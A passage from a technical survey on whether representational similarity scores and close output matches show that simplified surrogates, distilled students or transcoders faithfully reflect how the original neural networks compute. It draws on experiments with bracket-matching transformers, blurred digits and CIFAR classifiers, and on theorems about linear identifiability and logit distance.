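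A high score can still be useful when the correlation within the band is weak. In the invented data, every pair above 0.95 agrees on at least 84% of inputs, while no pair below 0.95 agrees on more than 80%. Someone relying on a surrogate would learn more from the lowest agreement among pairs with similar scores than from a correlation. Almudévar and Ortega plot something closer to this, the share of layer pairs at each level of similarity that pass a functional test, but their test compares accuracies instead of outputs.

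A direct test would fix one original network and one layer, splice in many surrogates that all score highly, and correlate their scores with KL divergence or top-1 agreement. The SAE experiments described earlier come close to this, with reconstruction error as the score. Reconstruction error predicted KL divergence among SAEs that differed only in size, but not between SAEs with different training objectives.

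## Choice of test inputs and behaviour on unfamiliar data

Every internal score depends on the inputs used to compute it. The matrices H and S have one row per input, so a difference between two networks affects the score only if it changes the activations on at least one of those inputs. Suppose the original has a neuron that is active only on French text, and the surrogate lacks that neuron. Every score computed on English text would be perfect, because the two networks' activations are identical there, but splicing in the surrogate could change every answer on French text.

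Comparing outputs has the same limitation. If a surrogate and its original give the same answer on 1,000 inputs drawn at random from some source, we can be 95% confident that they disagree on less than about 0.3% of inputs from that source. This bound doesn't apply to inputs from other sources. Yet Friedman and colleagues point out that people simplify a model partly to predict how it will behave in unfamiliar situations, including how it might fail.

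### Broad and narrow sets of images

The choice of inputs can change a CKA score from nearly perfect to zero. Suppose two image classifiers each have a neuron that takes one value for all dogs and another for all cars, with a variance of 10 over a mixed set of images. Each also has a second neuron, with a variance of 1, that responds to details within a category, but the details are unrelated between the two networks. On the mixed images, linear CKA is 10² / (10² + 1²), or 0.99. On dogs alone, the first neuron is constant, so centring removes it. Only the unrelated second neurons remain, and CKA is 0.

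*Dogs aren't Cars* uses this mechanism to explain high scores on broad image sets, and the same researchers used it in a competition. Re-Align (2026), a workshop on representational alignment at the ICLR machine-learning conference, asked entrants to find 1,000 photographs that made a collection of vision models as dissimilar as possible under CKA. The workshop paper *Maximizing Representational Divergence via Semantic Restriction* describes the winning entry. The team started from 6,250 ImageNet photographs of dogs and wild canids and used 25 models to search for the 1,000 that gave the lowest average CKA. On the organisers' set of about 141 models, the average was 0.446, compared with 0.607 for the entry in 72nd place.

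Some of the drop is due to the search, because the team picked these dog photographs for their low CKA. A comparison with 1,000 randomly chosen dog photographs would show how much came from restricting the subject to dogs, but the paper doesn't include one. *Dogs aren't Cars* goes too far in stating that the restriction removes the category signal entirely. ImageNet labels each breed as a separate class, so competent classifiers should still represent some of the differences between breeds in similar ways.

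A low CKA on dog images does not show that the models give different answers. They could all identify a beagle correctly while differing in how they represent its pose and background. The competition scored only CKA, so its results do not show whether the models also disagreed more about breeds.

The same team won the competition's other track, which asked for the 20 models with the highest average CKA. According to Re-Align's *Maximizing Alignment via the Densest k-Subgraph*, the best set consisted mostly of small convolutional networks, although the team had expected vision transformers to win. In the team's own tests, the small networks averaged 0.65, compared with 0.39 for the best set of transformers. The team suggests, but did not test, that small networks have too little capacity to develop distinctive representations, so they mostly share what any competent classifier must represent.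 If this is right, a high CKA between a small student and its teacher on varied photographs may show only that both can tell the main categories apart.

*Objective drives the consistency of representational similarity across datasets* (2025), the conference version of the study by Ciernik and colleagues, examines how consistent CKA scores are across datasets. The researchers computed CKA for every pair among 64 vision models on each of 23 datasets, then correlated the scores between every two datasets. The correlations averaged 0.756 (standard deviation 0.124), so pairs of models that were relatively similar on one dataset tended to be relatively similar on another. But the scores often changed considerably, especially for pairs in the middle of the range.

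The similarity scores were most consistent across datasets for models trained without labels, and least consistent when one model was trained on labelled images and the other on images with captions. Medical images and photographs of aircraft gave rankings unlike those from most other datasets. Someone who plans to use a surrogate on medical scans therefore can't rely on a CKA score measured on everyday photographs.

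CKA also tracked accuracy gaps better on some datasets than on others. The previous section described the contrast between single-subject datasets and ImageNet. *Objective drives the consistency of representational similarity across datasets* also reports that the relationship was consistently weak on specialised datasets, such as medical images, and varied widely among datasets that mix many kinds of subject.

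Ciernik and colleagues suggest that varied photographs contain enough context for networks to succeed in several ways, whereas telling similar flowers apart requires particular details. The dog result suggests another possible reason. Two networks can't get a high CKA on a set of flowers just by separating flowers from cars, so the score depends more on the details needed for the task.

### Networks that match brackets

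So far, we have changed the inputs without asking whether the networks had learned to handle them. In 2023, Friedman, Lampinen and colleagues compared networks on inputs unlike their training data (*Comparing Representational and Functional Similarity in Small Transformer Language Models*). They chose a task simple enough that they could largely work out how the networks solved it.

The networks read sequences of brackets and predicted the next bracket. After "[ ] ( [ ]", for example, the only closing bracket allowed is ")". The sequences used 20 types of bracket, with up to 10 levels of nesting in training. One test used arrangements of opening and closing brackets that had not occurred in training, and another used nesting up to 20 levels deep.

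Friedman and colleagues trained two-layer transformers with widths of 16, 32, 64, 128 and 256, using three random seeds for each width. An attention layer computes a "query" for the current position and a "key" for each earlier position, then reads mainly from positions whose keys match the query. In a known solution to the task, the first layer computes each position's nesting depth, and the second layer's keys and queries use that depth to find the bracket that needs closing. The trained networks appeared to work in much the same way, so the researchers expected networks with similar second-layer keys and queries to make similar predictions.

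In pairs of networks with the same width but different seeds, CKA between the second-layer keys and queries rose as width increased, while agreement between predictions on the unfamiliar sequences fell. Using CKA to predict which pairs would behave most alike on those sequences would therefore have led to the wrong choice of widths.

All the networks reached almost perfect accuracy on unseen arrangements, so they must have agreed on almost all of those and disagreed mainly on the deeply nested sequences. On deeper nesting, the widest networks reached their best accuracy early in training and then got worse. By the end of training, they agreed with each other less than the narrower networks did, although their keys and queries still had the highest CKA.

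Some of the rise in CKA with width could be a statistical artefact, because the score that unrelated representations get by chance grows with the number of neurons. The paper doesn't report a corrected score or how many positions were used in the calculation. PWCCA and Procrustes distance also gave different results for how similar the networks were. Each width had only three networks, and therefore three pairs to compare. The experiment clearly shows that a higher CKA doesn't always mean closer agreement, but it can't show how often the two move in opposite directions.

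Friedman and colleagues then calculated CKA for other parts of the networks, using the deeply nested sequences. CKA for the output of the second layer's MLP followed prediction agreement most closely during training. This MLP is the last component before the output, so little computation remains that could turn similar activations into different predictions. Even with the relevant inputs, it matters which component the score compares. However, the researchers identified the MLP by looking at the agreement they wanted to predict, so they would need to test it on new networks to find out whether it is reliable.

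### Simplified models on new inputs

In that experiment, neither network was built to imitate the other. *Interpretability Illusions in the Generalization of Simplified Models*, by the same researchers, tests actual surrogates. Friedman and colleagues trained bracket-matching transformers of width 32, simplified their second attention layer and ran the rest of each network unchanged. They tried three simplifications:

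- **Fewer dimensions.** They kept only the directions in which keys and queries varied most over 1,000 training sequences.
- **Clustering.** They grouped the keys and queries from those sequences into clusters, then replaced each new key or query with the nearest cluster centre.
- **One-hot attention.** Each position read only from the earlier position with the best-matching key, instead of a weighted mixture of positions. This simplification did not depend on any data.

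They measured how far the attention pattern moved from the original's, and how often the original and simplified networks made the same prediction.

| Test sequences | Accuracy of the original | Fewer dimensions or clustering | One-hot attention |
|---|---|---|---|
| Familiar arrangements, new bracket types | perfect | close match | close match |
| Unseen arrangements | nearly perfect | worse match | close match |
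| Deeper nesting | about 75% | worse match | worse match, but slightly more accurate than the original |

Four of the 32 dimensions were enough for the simplified network to agree with the original nearly 100% of the time on familiar arrangements. On unseen arrangements, the two networks often differed, even though the original still got almost everything right. Someone who had studied only the simplified network would have underestimated what the original could do.

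With one-hot attention, the simplified network differed from the original in the other direction, getting some deeply nested sequences right that the original got wrong. The original sometimes gave the right bracket the most attention but spread too much of the rest over other positions, and one-hot attention removed the attention to those positions. This kind of surrogate is more dangerous for an auditor looking for failures, because it can hide them.

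The errors reflect a loss of precision about depth in the simplified keys and queries. An opening bracket and its match always have an even number of brackets between them, and the original's keys and queries prominently encode whether a position's depth is odd or even. A version with eight dimensions preserved this feature but encoded the exact depth less precisely. It made more mistakes than the original at depths 11 and 12, just beyond the training range. On unseen arrangements, simplified networks often attended to a position an even number of places away from the correct one.

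The longest sequence in the familiar test had 28 brackets, whereas training sequences were often much longer, so the test was easier than a typical sample of the training data. Ignoring the bracket types and the limit on depth, 28 brackets can be arranged in 2,674,440 ways, so almost any long sequence has an arrangement that did not occur in training. When Friedman and colleagues drew fresh sequences from the training distribution, the results were nearly identical to those for long sequences with unseen arrangements. The simplified networks were therefore unreliable on ordinary new data too, which did not show up in the familiar test because its sequences were short.

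Friedman and colleagues consider whether fitting the simplification to a wider range of data would close the gap. It might help with deep nesting, where the original may use directions that hardly vary on shallower sequences. But a direction can also matter for the answer despite having low variance on all the available data, like the small activation b in the earlier two-neuron example. An SAE also learns from a chosen set of activations, so it could miss both kinds of direction, though this study did not include SAEs.

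Reducing dimensions and clustering each also changed the attention pattern more on the unfamiliar sequences. An internal comparison on those sequences would therefore have given a warning, unlike CKA on the keys and queries in the other bracket experiment. In this experiment, the researchers changed one component and kept the rest of the network, while the separately trained networks in the other experiment also had different later layers.

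### From brackets to computer code

The researchers repeated the test on a more realistic task, predicting the next character of a computer program. They trained transformers on Java functions with at most three levels of nested brackets. Each transformer had four layers, and each layer had four heads that attend separately. They then simplified one attention head at a time by reducing the number of dimensions in its keys and queries.

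Agreement with the original was higher on new Java functions than on functions in JavaScript, PHP and Go, and the difference was statistically significant at every level of simplification. But agreement did not differ clearly on Java functions with deeper nesting. Friedman and colleagues suggest that code written by people contains other clues to the right bracket, so a network can often predict it without tracking the nesting exactly.

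The gap was larger for closing brackets and for names already used in the function, and smaller for spaces and Java keywords. One head stood out on repeated names. Reducing its keys and queries from 64 dimensions to 16 lowered agreement on those names to 75% in Java and to as little as 61% in another language. The head appeared to be an "induction head", which finds an earlier occurrence of the current text and helps the network copy what came next. Averaging over all characters would partly hide this failure, because many characters are easy to predict from the text just before them.

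These figures cover only characters that the original predicted correctly. Agreement was lower on characters it got wrong, though the gap between Java and the other languages was generally smaller there. A surrogate tested only on characters the original got right can therefore look more faithful than it is, which matters if the aim is to predict mistakes.

The gap did not appear in every test of unfamiliar data. On SCAN, an artificial task in which a network translates instructions such as "turn thrice" into a series of commands, simplifying attention heads caused no noticeable gap when the instructions used a familiar verb in new combinations, and a small gap when the sequences were longer than those in training. All the networks were small, and the researchers simplified only one component at a time. They suggest that simplifying a whole circuit might produce larger gaps, but they did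 not test this.

### Blurred digits

Bertram and colleagues designed an experiment to change networks while keeping their internal similarity scores high. Using MNIST, a collection of handwritten digits, they trained 20 small convolutional networks normally and 20 with an extra objective that made neurons preferring the same digit respond more alike. The extra objective changed which neurons contributed to each answer, but accuracy on clean digits stayed above 98%.

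Adding the extra objective barely changed the scores. Mean CKA was 0.976 with and without it, RSA was 0.961 with it and 0.958 without it, and the Procrustes-based score was 0.941 with it and 0.950 without it. None of these differences was statistically significant. With an objective five times as strong, CKA with the normally trained network fell to 0.936, so the scores are at least somewhat sensitive to this kind of change.

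The researchers blurred the digits to test behaviour on unfamiliar data. Over the three strongest levels of blur, the normally trained networks averaged 31.8% accuracy and the others 28.2%. This difference was significant at the 5% level, but the results for individual blur levels are less convincing.

| Strength of blur | Normal training | Extra objective | p-value |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 98.6% | 98.3% | 0.004 |
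| 2 | 87.0% | 87.3% | 0.85 |
| 3 | 62.1% | 61.0% | 0.63 |
| 4 | 43.2% | 38.7% | 0.16 |
| 5 | 30.5% | 25.6% | 0.06 |
| 6 | 21.6% | 20.4% | 0.70 |

No single level of blur produced a significant difference, and at the mildest level the networks with the extra objective were slightly more accurate. The overall result depends on averaging only the three strongest levels. The networks may well differ in robustness, but this is modest evidence that they do.

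The researchers calculated the internal scores on 500 clean digits, not on the blurred ones. High scores on clean digits evidently don't guarantee equal robustness to blur, but the scores might have differed if the networks had processed the blurred images. The behavioural comparison is between the networks' accuracies, so it doesn't show how often they gave the same answers.

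## Similar outputs from dissimilar representations

After checking that a student's outputs match its teacher's, a researcher may want to study the student's layers to learn how the teacher works. This makes sense only if matching outputs imply matching internals. The stitching results gave one reason to doubt that, since many pairs of layers held the same information about a task in dissimilar representations. SAEs trained on KL divergence gave another, because they reconstructed activations worse than conventional SAEs that raised the loss by the same amount. Several theorems from 2025 and 2026 show how closely outputs must match, and what else must hold, to guarantee that the representations match too.

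### Identical outputs fix the last layer

Most classifiers and language models produce their outputs in the same way. The last layer turns an input x into a vector h(x), the *embedding*. Each possible output y has its own vector u_y, the *unembedding*. Their dot product is the output's logit, and a softmax turns the logits into probabilities:

p(y | x) = exp(h(x)·u_y) / Σ exp(h(x)·u_k),

where the sum runs over all outputs k.

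Suppose a surrogate of the same form, with embeddings s(x) and unembeddings v_y, gives exactly the same probabilities on every input, and both networks have D-dimensional embeddings. Then a single invertible linear map turns all the surrogate's embeddings into the original's. Researchers call this result *linear identifiability*. Nielsen, Marconato and colleagues (2025), in *When Does Closeness in Distribution Imply Representational Similarity?*, give a proof adapted from earlier work:

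1. Pick one output as a reference and call it 0. The logarithm of p(y | x) / p(0 | x) is h(x)·(u_y − u_0), because the softmax's denominator cancels. Equal probabilities therefore mean that h(x)·(u_y − u_0) = s(x)·(v_y − v_0).
2. Write this equation for D different outputs and stack the results. This gives U h(x) = V s(x), where the rows of U are the differences u_y − u_0 and the rows of V are the differences v_y − v_0.
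3. If U is invertible, then h(x) = U⁻¹V s(x), with the same matrix for every input.

The last step requires D outputs whose differences from the reference are linearly independent. The inputs' embeddings must also vary in D independent directions, which makes the map invertible. These two requirements form the *diversity condition*. Without it, the proof would fail if, for example, the embeddings were three-dimensional but the unembeddings all lay in a plane. The embedding coordinate perpendicular to that plane would never affect a logit, so it could take any value.

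The condition can hold only if there are more outputs than dimensions. GPT-2 easily meets this requirement, with about 50,000 tokens and far fewer dimensions, but a ten-class image classifier with 512 neurons in its last layer does not.

Even when the condition holds, the result guarantees a mean CCA of 1 only for the last layer before the output. CKA can still be low there because the linear map may stretch some directions much more than others. The networks can also differ in depth and architecture, and their earlier layers may have nothing in common.

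### Nearly identical outputs leave it free

No student matches its teacher exactly, so we need to know whether the result still holds when their outputs differ slightly. Nielsen and colleagues prove that it does not if we measure the difference by KL divergence.

In a version with four labels, the original's embeddings are two-dimensional and have length 1. Images of cats, dogs, ships and trucks lie in that order around a circle, a quarter turn apart, and each label's unembedding points in the same direction as its images. In the surrogate, dogs and ships swap places, and so do their unembeddings. No linear map turns one arrangement into the other. Cats and ships have opposite embeddings in the original, and any linear map would keep them opposite, but in the surrogate they are at right angles.

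If the unembeddings have length 3, the original gives a cat image probabilities of 0.907 for cat, 0.045 for dog, 0.002 for ship and 0.045 for truck. The surrogate swaps the probabilities for dog and ship, so the KL divergence is 0.13 nats. If we lengthen the unembeddings to 12, both networks give one class a probability close to 1 for every image, and the KL divergence falls to 0.00007 nats. The embeddings don't change, so mean CCA is 0.5 at both lengths. Top-1 agreement is also the same at both, at 100%.

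Nielsen and colleagues prove that similar pairs exist for any embedding of two or more dimensions, provided there are more outputs than dimensions. In their own simulation, they permuted the labels so thoroughly that the two sets of embeddings had almost no linear relationship:

| Length of unembeddings | KL divergence (nats) | Mean CCA |
|---|---|---|
| 3 | 0.8866 | 0.0006 |
| 6 | 0.2230 | 0.0007 |
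| 9 | 0.0369 | 0.0004 |
| 12 | 0.0055 | 0.0006 |
| 15 | 0.0008 | 0.0008 |
| 18 | 0.0001 | 0.0010 |

The same construction shows that two networks can both get as close as we like to zero training loss and still have embeddings that no linear map relates. The paper suggests this could matter for language models, because often all but a few next tokens have probabilities near zero.

They also looked for the effect in trained networks, using ten ResNet-18 classifiers trained on CIFAR-10 with different random seeds, each with a two-dimensional embedding. Some labels, such as "cat" and "dog", were neighbours in every network, but the positions of others varied. In one network the "truck" images lay between "automobile" and "ship", and in another between "automobile" and "horse". These two networks had test losses of 1.19 and 1.18 nats, and the mean CCA between them was 0.55.

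This pair shows that equally good networks can arrange their labels differently, but the two networks' outputs were too far apart to show the same for networks with close outputs. The KL divergence between them was about 1.1 nats, which means that the second network gave an output sampled from the first about a third of the probability that the first gave it, on average (a geometric mean). The two-dimensional embedding may also exaggerate the effect, because each label on a circle has only two neighbours. Putting trucks next to ships then means moving something else away, whereas in a higher-dimensional space a label can be close to many others.

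### Distances that count unlikely outputs

KL divergence misses the rearrangement because it weights each output's change in log-probability by the output's probability. If an output's probability falls from 10⁻⁴ to 10⁻⁸, KL hardly changes, but the output's logit has to fall by about 9 relative to the top output's. That drop requires a large change in the last-layer embedding or the unembeddings.

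Nielsen and colleagues therefore propose the *log-likelihood variance distance*, which gives unlikely outputs as much weight as likely ones. For each output, they take its log-probability under each network and divide it by the standard deviation, over inputs, of that network's log-odds for the output against a reference. They then subtract one result from the other and compute the standard deviation of the difference over inputs. The distance is the largest such value over outputs, or the largest from a similar calculation that swaps the roles of inputs and outputs, whichever is greater. (Two small extra terms make it a proper distance.)

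If this distance is ε, then the dissimilarity between the representations is at most 2Dε, where D is the embedding dimension. The dissimilarity score runs from 0 to 1 and is based on how strongly the best-matched directions vary together, after rescaling every coordinate to unit variance. Since the score cannot exceed 1, the bound is informative only if ε is below 1/(2D). This threshold is 0.25 for a two-dimensional embedding but about 0.0007 for one with 768 dimensions. In the simulation, the distance stayed at about 1.32 while KL fell almost to zero, so the distance did detect the rearrangement. For the CIFAR-10 pair, it was about 1.55, far too large for the bound to be informative.

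A simpler measure followed in February 2026. Nielsen, Marconato and colleagues (2026), in *Logit Distance Bounds Representational Similarity*, first shift each network's logits so that they average zero for every input. The squared *logit distance* d² is then the squared difference between the two networks' logits, summed over outputs and averaged over inputs. They prove that

mean CCA ≥ 1 − d² / (Dμ),

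where μ is the variance of the D-th principal component of the original's logits, the smallest variance that its D-dimensional embedding produces. If D = 2, μ = 4 and d² = 0.8, mean CCA is at least 0.9. If μ were only 0.1, the right-hand side would be −3 and the bound would be useless. The smallest variance matters because mean CCA counts every direction equally, including directions in which the logits barely vary.

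A small logit distance also guarantees a small KL divergence, since KL is at most d²/2. Going from KL to logit distance is much harder. It requires a floor τ below which neither network's probabilities ever fall, and even then the guarantee is only

d² ≤ 4 (ln τ)² / τ × KL.

With 50,000 tokens, τ is at most 1/50,000. Even in that best case, a KL divergence of 0.001 nats guarantees only that d² is below about 23,000. Nielsen and colleagues show that the factor 1/τ can't be improved, apart from logarithmic terms.

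Mean CCA can equal 1 for both the embeddings and the unembeddings of two networks that give different outputs. For example, suppose a surrogate reverses the sign of every embedding and keeps the original's unembeddings. Both scores are perfect, but every logit has the wrong sign, so the surrogate ranks last whatever the original ranks first. For the outputs to match, the linear map between the embeddings has to be paired with a matching inverse map between the unembeddings. A stricter score, *linear identifiability dissimilarity*, computes the map from the unembeddings and measures its error on the embeddings. Under conditions slightly stronger than diversity, this score is zero exactly when the two networks' outputs are identical, and it stays small when the logit distance is small and the unembeddings are well spread out.

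These guarantees are less surprising given that, under the diversity condition, the embedding is an invertible linear function of the log-odds. Knowing all the log-odds precisely is therefore close to measuring the embedding itself. This argument doesn't extend to earlier layers, and Nielsen and colleagues have no comparable result for them.

### Students trained on KL or on logits

The theory suggests that students trained to match logits should resemble their teachers internally more than students trained on KL divergence. Nielsen and colleagues tested this on three datasets: artificial points with 7 labels, CIFAR-100 photographs, and computer-generated images of 33 kinds of bird. For each dataset, they trained five teachers and, for each teacher, five students of each type. The table omits students trained on absolute instead of squared logit differences; their results were similar.

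| Dataset | Network | Accuracy | Mean CCA with teacher | Linear identifiability dissimilarity |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Artificial | Teacher | 99.9% | – | – |
| | Student trained on KL | 99.9% | 0.58 | 49.5 |
| | Student trained on squared logit distance | 99.9% | 0.999 | 0.20 |
| CIFAR-100 | Teacher | 54.0% | – | – |
| | Student trained on KL | 48.0% | 0.52 | 87.6 |
| | Student trained on squared logit distance | 49.3% | 0.76 | 0.66 |
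| Birds | Teacher | 91% | – | – |
| | Student trained on KL | 93% | 0.42 | 3,100 |
| | Student trained on squared logit distance | 92% | 0.99 | 1.6 |

The bird images also had labels for attributes such as crest colour, and the teachers had trained on these as well as on species. A linear classifier could identify the right attribute out of 33 from a teacher's embedding 92% of the time, compared with 3% for guessing. Its accuracy was 72% on students trained with squared logit distance and 6% on those trained with KL. A linear classifier could therefore find almost none of the teacher's concepts in a KL-trained student, even though that student identified species slightly more accurately than the teacher.

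These results do not quite show that networks with close outputs can have different internal representations. On the artificial data and the birds, the logit-trained students also had a lower KL divergence from the teacher than the students trained to minimise it. The KL-trained students had worse outputs by both measures, so their poor internal match could partly reflect less successful training. Nielsen and colleagues do not report a lower KL divergence for the logit-trained students on CIFAR-100, so that comparison is cleaner, but the gap in mean CCA was smaller there.

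A drawback of training on logits is that the student also learns to match the teacher's logits for unlikely outputs, which may be noise. Nielsen and colleagues have not yet tried it on language models, where the diversity condition is most likely to hold.

### The same function with any hidden layer

The results so far concern the last layer. Representations in earlier layers can vary more without changing the output, and linear networks are simple enough to show exactly how much. *Not all solutions are created equal* (Braun, Grant and Saxe, presented at a conference in July 2025) studies networks that compute W₂W₁x, where W₁ and W₂ are weight matrices and the hidden layer is h = W₁x.

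The argument for CCA's invariance applies exactly here. For any invertible matrix Q, replacing W₁ with QW₁ and W₂ with W₂Q⁻¹ changes the hidden layer from h to Qh but leaves the output unchanged.

The three networks below perfectly copy two independent inputs, each with mean 0 and variance 1. Each layer only multiplies its two values by the numbers shown.

| | Network 1 | Network 2 | Balanced network |
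|---|---|---|---|
| First layer multiplies by | 10 and 0.1 | 0.1 and 10 | 1 and 1 |
| Second layer multiplies by | 0.1 and 10 | 10 and 0.1 | 1 and 1 |
| Hidden layer for input (3, 2) | (30, 0.2) | (0.3, 20) | (3, 2) |
| Output for input (3, 2) | (3, 2) | (3, 2) | (3, 2) |
| Sum of squared weights | 200.02 | 200.02 | 4 |

The matrix Q that turns Network 1 into Network 2 multiplies the first neuron by 0.01 and the second by 100. The two networks give the same output for every possible input, but the linear CKA between their hidden layers is only 0.0002. Their mean CCA is 1, because CCA does not change under invertible linear maps.

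The reverse is just as easy. Changing W₂ alone gives a network with a different function and exactly the same hidden layer.

### Which solutions have a fixed similarity structure

Braun, Grant and Saxe then ask for which solutions the task alone determines the table of similarities between inputs. In the example, the balanced network has the smallest possible sum of squared weights. The other networks that reach this minimum differ from the balanced one only by a rotation or reflection of the hidden layer, which leaves every dot product unchanged, so any two of them have a CKA of 1.

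The paper proves that this holds generally for solutions that minimise the total squared weights, and for solutions that minimise the squared hidden activations plus the squared weights of the second layer. These two classes coincide if the inputs are uncorrelated and have equal variance. Otherwise each class has its own fixed table, so RSA can give two networks an imperfect similarity score even if they compute the same function and each belongs to one of these classes. Outside these classes, almost any table is possible.

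The three networks in the table are equally robust to noisy inputs, because noise added to x reaches the output through the product W₂W₁, which is the same for all of them. If the noise has a standard deviation of 0.1 on each input, each network's average squared output error is 0.02. Robustness to input noise is therefore not a reason for a network to settle on a minimum-norm solution, though there might be other practical reasons.

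Unlike input noise, noise in the weights affects the networks unequally. If we add independent noise with a standard deviation of 0.1 to every weight, including the zeros, the average squared output error is 0.08 for the balanced network and 4.0 for each of the others. The correct output's average squared length is 2. In Network 1, the second layer multiplies any disturbance of the second hidden neuron by 10, while the first neuron's large activation magnifies any disturbance of the second layer's weights. *Not all solutions are created equal* proves that the networks least affected by weight noise are exactly those that minimise hidden activations and second-layer weights, and that these have a fixed similarity table. Neither good performance on new data nor robustness to input noise requires a fixed table.

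### Spare neurons in nonlinear networks

A ReLU network allows fewer changes that preserve its outputs, because ReLU does not commute with most linear maps. We can still reorder its neurons, or multiply a neuron's input weights by a positive number and divide its output weights by the same number. We can also add neurons whose output weights are zero, or split a neuron into two copies that each send half the original signal. All of these except reordering can change the similarity table.

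Braun, Grant and Saxe applied such changes to handwritten-digit classifiers with 1,024 hidden neurons. Weight noise harmed most of the altered networks more than the originals, as in the linear case. Networks with duplicated neurons were more robust than the other altered ones, because the noise in the two copies partly averages out.

A looser test required only that the network's predicted digit for each training image stay the same while its hidden activations were optimised towards a chosen pattern. Together, the activations for 1,024 images formed a picture of two elephants.

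Researchers made all these networks dissimilar on purpose. *Discovering alternative solutions beyond the simplicity bias in recurrent neural networks* (2025) describes a training method that penalises a network whenever a linear regression can predict its activity from that of networks trained earlier on the same task. The resulting networks still solved standard neuroscience tasks, but their geometry and dynamics differed from those of the usual solutions.

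Ordinary training can also produce networks that perform equally well but differ greatly inside. Huang and Rajan (2026) found this when they studied thousands of recurrent networks trained on memory and decision-making tasks, in *Measuring and Controlling Solution Degeneracy Across Task-Trained Recurrent Neural Networks*. Both studies matched networks by task performance, which is weaker than matching their outputs on each input.

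### Wider networks and harder tasks

Other evidence suggests that training tends to lead to similar solutions. Nielsen and colleagues (2025) trained small classifiers on points in a plane, labeled by angle. They used hidden layers of 16 to 256 neurons and 20 random seeds for each width. Wider networks had more similar embeddings and closer output distributions, as measured by the log-likelihood variance distance. Both measures varied less between seeds as width increased.

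This experiment kept only networks with over 90% accuracy and gave all of them two-dimensional embeddings, so it doesn't show that width has the same effect in large models. In the bracket-matching experiments described earlier, wider transformers had higher CKA but agreed less on unfamiliar sequences.

In 2026, Yamins and Nayebi made a more ambitious argument for convergence, based on the idea that a harder task leaves fewer ways of solving it. They measure difficulty by the smallest number of nonlinear units that a layer needs for the network to reach a given loss. Under their first theorem, mentioned in the discussion of CKA, a linear match at two adjacent layers forces individual neurons to match too, up to rescaling. The task's difficulty determines how many neurons must match. If a task needs at least 60 units in a layer of 100, and none of the units the networks use is redundant, at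 least 60% of one network's neurons must have a match in the other.

A second theorem removes most of the assumption that the networks already match. It starts with a match at the final layer only and works backwards one layer at a time, a process Yamins and Nayebi call "zippering".

For a ReLU network, the reasoning for each backward step is roughly as follows. The values at a layer are weighted sums of the ReLU units before it, and each unit puts a kink in those sums wherever its input crosses zero. An invertible linear map can't remove a kink, so if such a map relates the two networks' sums, their kinks must be in the same places. If no unit is redundant, each kink belongs to one unit in each network, and those two units must compute the same thing up to rescaling. So the previous layer matches too, and the argument repeats.

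If the assumptions of both theorems held, two networks with identical output probabilities would also have matching internals. Linear identifiability would make their last layers match up to a linear map, and zippering would extend the match back through the earlier layers.

Real networks never match exactly, so Yamins and Nayebi also prove an approximate version. Suppose the squared error at the final layer is e², each backward step can multiply the error by up to L, and a neuron counts as matched if it reaches accuracy θ. The share of matched neurons r steps back, in a layer of d neurons, is then at least

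1 − e² L²ʳ / ((1 − θ)² d),

provided the final error is small enough. With e² = 0.001, L = 3, θ = 0.9 and d = 1,000, the guarantee is 99.9% one layer back, 93% three layers back and 34% four layers back. Five layers back, it is below zero. These figures are invented, because Yamins and Nayebi have not calculated L for any real architecture. They do show how quickly a guarantee based on outputs can run out in a deep network.

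The empirical evidence cited includes measurements on separately trained networks similar to AlexNet. Linear maps related these networks well before each nonlinearity, much less well after it, and well again before the next. Other cited work on recurrent networks found that harder tasks made the dynamics more similar across random seeds, even as the weights became more different.

### Where the assumptions differ

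The theorems on the two sides do not contradict each other. They assume different things about the networks and use different standards of similarity.

| | Dissimilar representations possible | Similar representations required |
|---|---|---|
| Match in outputs | small KL divergence, or equal accuracy | identical probabilities, or a small enough logit distance |
| Spare neurons | allowed | excluded by zippering |
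| Scale of weights | free | minimal, if CKA or RSA is the standard |
| Standard of similarity | CKA and RSA in the linear networks, a linear map in the KL construction | a linear map, or individual neurons up to rescaling |

Even if Yamins and Nayebi's theory holds in full, differences in neuron scale can still lower similarity scores. Under their theorem, ReLU neurons match up to rescaling, and the two networks in the copying example differ only by rescaling. If the same thing happened in a ReLU network, the neurons would match perfectly under the theory, but CKA would be 0.0002. Redundant neurons have a similar effect, because 100 copies of a neuron change the dot products as much as multiplying its activation by 10. Yamins and Nayebi acknowledge that copies and unequal scaling can make RSA and CKA scores low for networks that compute the same thing, and propose removing these effects before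 comparing.

In their benchmark, Bo and colleagues found that CKA and RSA tracked behaviour better than linear regression did. Yamins and Nayebi attribute this to the many untrained and weak networks in the collection. They expect regression to do better than CKA and RSA among networks that all perform a hard task well, but have not tested this.

The most doubtful assumption is that networks have no redundant units. Yamins and Nayebi argue that large models probably use much of their width, because making them larger still lowers their loss. This evidence is indirect, and a layer can use most of its neurons while some of them duplicate others. They suggest testing the assumption by pruning networks or retraining them with narrower layers. They also prove that their backward steps fail only for a vanishingly small set of weight settings, but trained weights aren't random, and nobody has shown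 that they fall outside that set.

In transformers, according to Yamins and Nayebi's analysis, individual MLP neurons and attention heads should match between networks, but the coordinates of the residual stream need to match only up to a linear map. A student's residual stream could therefore look quite different from its teacher's when compared coordinate by coordinate, even in the most favourable case.

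Few surrogates come close to meeting these conditions. A student is usually trained on KL divergence, which gives almost no guarantee of similar representations even at the last layer, and it often has a different width from its teacher. A dictionary of millions of sparse features probably contains redundant units. Using a student to explain its teacher therefore requires comparing their internals directly, however well their outputs match. Logit distance is a good first check that takes little extra computation, because it uses the same forward passes as KL divergence. If KL divergence is small and logit distance is large, the networks give similar probabilities to likely outputs but different logits to unlikely ones, and their last layers may have little in common.

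## Matching activations and outputs from a different computation

A surrogate may match the original network's internals and outputs but produce those outputs through a different computation. Olah (2025) points out in *A Toy Model of Mechanistic (Un)Faithfulness* that two sorting programs can return the same list after quite different steps. He calls a surrogate mechanistically faithful if it uses the same mechanism as the original. Bertram and colleagues similarly distinguish what a population of neurons does collectively from how it does it. They argue that RSA, CKA and decoding accuracy are evidence only of what the population does.

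This risk is greater for transcoders than for SAEs, because transcoders model a computation and not just the activations at one point. A transcoder can have readable features and low error on its training data and still misrepresent how the MLP computes its output from its input.

### A transcoder for the absolute value

Olah's toy model takes a list of numbers and returns the absolute value of each one. Two ReLU units per number do this exactly:

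|x| = ReLU(x) + ReLU(−x).

In the training data, each number is either zero or a random value between −1 and 1. A transcoder trained on this data, with a penalty for many active features, learns almost exactly these units.

Olah then made one input, p, turn up repeatedly. It has 1 in the first three places and 0 everywhere else. When p made up 5% of the data, the transcoder learned an extra "datapoint feature", which adds

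p × ReLU(λ(x₁ + x₂ + x₃) − b)

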